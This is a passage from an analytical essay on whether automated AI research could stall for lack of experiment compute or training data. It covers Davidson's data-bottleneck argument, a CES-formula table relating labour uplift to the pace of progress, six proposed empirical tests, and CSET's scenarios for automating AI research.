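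Outsiders might also see a slowdown because a company keeps its best models to itself. Even among the models Anthropic has announced, someone who followed only the Opus models would have missed a jump. By the company's own figures, Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was close to it.

Deliberate pauses are easier to recognise, at least when companies announce them. Progress should also catch up quickly once a pause ends, which would not happen if progress had plateaued.

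### Could data run out first?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem, because better software needs less data to reach the same ability and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

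Data quality is a more serious problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models that its AI can learn from. These methods can raise data to the level of the best human work. To improve it further, AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one.

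Davidson replies that this would be about equally hard at every later stage. Suppose successive doublings of software efficiency would otherwise take 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 4.5, 3.2 and 2.3 months, so progress would be slower throughout but would still accelerate.

Davidson makes a similar argument about new methods. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, so AI may at first be worse at using it than at using existing methods. Companies could generate large numbers of examples or develop models that learn from fewer. Davidson would be surprised if all these data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

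The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays the same. If each new generation of methods needed many more artificial examples than the last, the steps could get longer. Davidson also relies on remedies that use a lot of computing power. An AI that thinks for a long time to write better training examples uses chips that could have run experiments, so a shortage of data could turn into a shortage of chips. Extra chips would then help a company that had originally lacked data.

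Davidson is less confident about the period before full automation, when he thinks a lack of training data could significantly delay automation. There are plenty of examples of good code but few of good research taste, so companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. If progress slows before AI takes over research, a lack of data could therefore well be the cause, rather than limited computing power. That explanation is weaker for a slowdown afterwards.

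He also concedes that algorithms that work well only in large training runs could very plausibly block an explosion. If holding training compute constant would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, the estimate of r, the returns to software research, would halve too. Davidson and Houlden's median would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. He counts this as a shortage of computing power because it would occur no matter how much data a company had.

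### Why today's data cannot settle the matter

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula shows how large the labour uplift must be before a ceiling becomes visible. The table assumes fixed experiment compute and equal weights on labour and compute. The figures for overall pace assume that software used to provide half of all progress and that training compute keeps growing as before.

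| ρ | Software pace, uplift of 10 | Software pace, uplift of 100 | Overall pace, uplift of 10 | Overall pace, uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

At an uplift of 10, the overall pace is between 1.7 and 2.1 in every row, so METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is consistent with all three. At an uplift of 100, an estimate with the same relative precision could distinguish a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.4.

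Nobody knows the uplift precisely either, and estimates for Anthropic range from about 2.5 to 12. An uplift of 6 with ρ at 0 gives the same pace as an uplift of 10 with ρ at −0.4, so mistaking 6 for 10 would make ρ look like −0.4 when it is 0. An error of that size matters less at higher uplifts. An estimate of 100 would have to be more than six times too high to cause the same confusion.

Most technical workers are far below that level. In METR's May 2026 survey, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 in March 2027. An uplift of 2.5 makes software progress 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast in all three rows.

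Another problem would remain even with more accurate surveys. If labour and experiment compute both triple, the formula makes software progress three times as fast whatever the value of ρ. So if Anthropic added experiment compute in step with its labour uplift, as Tadepalli thinks likely, we could learn almost nothing from its recent progress about what would happen if it stopped getting more chips.

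### Six tests

Most of the useful evidence is inside AI companies.

| Sign of a plateau | Who holds the data | What is public now | Result that would count against a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift rises while the pace stalls | AI companies, and METR in part | staff surveys and capability indices | the pace keeps rising with the uplift |
| Companies move chips from customers to experiments | AI companies | some spending totals, and a one-week breakdown from Anthropic | the share for experiments stays flat or falls |
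| Chip rental prices rise | cloud companies and firms that track prices | several price indices | rents fall while AI research labour grows |
| Companies with more compute pull ahead | AI companies | estimates of total computing power, and benchmark scores | a company with far fewer chips improves its software just as fast |
| Progress quickens when a data centre opens | AI companies | approximate opening dates | software improves no faster with many more chips for experiments |
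| Gains in small tests disappear at large scale | AI companies | a few studies on small models | small tests reliably predict large results |

Comparing uplift with pace is the most direct test, but it could wrongly suggest that computing power is the limit. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all research tasks while progress was still held up by a task only people could do, such as setting the direction of research. Uplift on ordinary tasks would then rise while the pace stalled, even with plenty of chips. Trials like METR's pilot with a fixed research task would track uplift better than staff surveys.

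If a company moves chips to research, we need to know how many run experiments and how many run AI researchers to interpret the move. If progress has plateaued for lack of computing power, the company should want more experiments and have little use for more AI labour. OpenAI's fast-growing use of AI for coding suggests that it had not reached such a plateau by July 2026.

This split could eventually show how well labour replaces experiments. Suppose AI does all the research, and a company has 100 times as much labour per unit of experiment compute as today. If it divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments to get the most progress, the formula with equal weights predicts that half will run AI researchers if ρ is 0, 28% if it is −0.2 and 14% if it is −0.4. Until AI does all the research, the share running AI researchers will also grow because AI is replacing people, so changes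 in the share will be hard to interpret.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report the compute they use for experiments separately from the compute they use for internal use of AI. Companies probably track this closely already, because they plan and reserve chips for large training runs months ahead. But competitors could learn a lot from the figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals.

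Outsiders can follow rental prices week by week. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, and the H100 did until late 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) described a fall of 64% from the peak in late 2024.

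The size of these movements depends on which prices one uses. Crosley also cites an index that fell by only 23% between September 2024 and June 2025. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. Some indices combine several kinds of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average that draws on cloud companies, marketplaces and surveys of contract prices.

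Weekly changes in rental prices can also differ between chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in late November the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose by 4.7%, while the rent for the more expensive B300 fell by 5.7%. A useful test would have to follow the same kind of contract for at least several months.

Even a clear rise in chip rents doesn't show who needs the chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in early 2026 largely to customers using AI agents and generating images and video. Expensive memory also contributed, by raising server prices so much that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. In November, paid use of large AI models grew by 79%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), and chip rents rose as well. Higher rents would be better evidence of a plateau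 if customers' use were growing slowly. A large fall in rents would be easier to interpret, since a company that badly needed to run more experiments would rent the idle chips.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests checking whether software progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of computing power or from the same researchers repeatedly. If progress is plateauing, computing power should matter most. But it could matter almost as much in an explosion, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. So if companies with more chips pull ahead, we can't tell whether progress is plateauing or exploding. It would be more informative if a company with a third of its rival's chips kept improving its software equally fast without copying the rival's methods.

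New data centres offer something close to a natural experiment, because they open on particular dates and construction delays usually have nothing to do with how research is going. The effect of extra chips should be large on a plateau. At an uplift of 100 and a ρ of −0.4, doubling experiment compute makes software progress 80% faster, while doubling labour makes it only 9% faster. At a ρ of 0, doubling either one makes it 41% faster. The comparison must use software efficiency, because a bigger cluster also allows a bigger training run, which improves the model even without better algorithms. It would also require knowing how many of the new chips went to experiments, which outsiders usually don't know.

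Companies could run the last test with records they probably already have, by checking whether ideas that did well in small experiments also did well when tried at a larger scale. If few did, extra AI researchers with small budgets will mostly produce false leads. If nearly all did, large experiments are less necessary. AI might also learn to predict which ideas will work at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That is slight evidence against a plateau, but predicting benchmark results is easier than predicting which methods will work in the largest training runs.

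No single test is decisive, but a plateau would be hard to deny if the uplift kept rising while the pace stalled, and if software progress also sped up whenever a company gave its researchers more chips. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets, which would test the effect of extra chips most cleanly because differences between teams would average out.

### Why new data may not end the dispute

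*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concluded that more data from inside AI companies might still not produce agreement. The paper followed a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society often talked past one another because they expected automation to proceed in different ways.

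The CSET report describes four scenarios for automating AI research. In the first, AI automates more and more of the work, and progress accelerates without limit. In the second, AI automates just as much, but each experiment yields too little for progress to keep accelerating. In the third, progress remains limited by a few tasks that AI can't do. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, and they remain essential even if progress is very fast. A chip shortage fits the second scenario best. AI does a growing share of research at first in all four, so we can't use more evidence of automation to tell which is right.

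Each side can also explain away results that seem to contradict its view. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon improve. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the gains will speed up the automation of everything else, while those who expect slow progress think AI is running through the easy tasks and will soon stall.

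The same number can support different forecasts. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a 2025 essay, describes a slow scenario in which AI makes AI researchers about twice as fast but still hasn't transformed the world by 2035. In late 2026, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled helped persuade several forecasters to expect automated research in 2027. The two figures measure different things, but someone who expects the slow scenario could accept that AI was already helping researchers a great deal and still expect progress to stall.

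Toner and colleagues want much better data. They propose tracking whether AI can complete long tasks, handle messy ones and learn new skills on the job. They also propose a ladder of benchmarks that starts with engineering and moves up to running experiments, then proposing ideas, then setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next might help predict when it will reach the top, though clear evidence about the top rung might come only shortly before full automation.

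The proposed indicators inside companies include hiring, the size of the tasks people hand over to AI, and the gap between internal and public models. Two others are more relevant to chips. The first is how much compute a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance, which CSET considers especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. The second is how research spending is divided among staff, AI agents and compute. CSET doesn't prioritize it, but it would be among the most useful indicators for detecting a plateau.

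Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. CSET found that recent transparency rules in the European Union and California did little to cover these indicators. It suggests companies could give detailed figures to governments and more general ones to the public, but warns that strict legal requirements could reduce what they share informally. In Forethought's November podcast, Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making the data public.

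CSET's pessimism seems partly justified. METR's assessment led some forecasters to shift their forecasts by years within weeks, so new evidence can change minds. But they changed their minds about how much AI already speeds up research, and the assessment contained little information about a ceiling. The two sides could make the question of a ceiling easier to settle by committing to predictions now. With fixed experiment compute and an uplift of 100, someone who believes ρ is −0.4 should expect an overall pace of about 2.5, while someone who believes it is 0 should expect 5.5. Both would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the uplift and how to correct for any chips that companies add.
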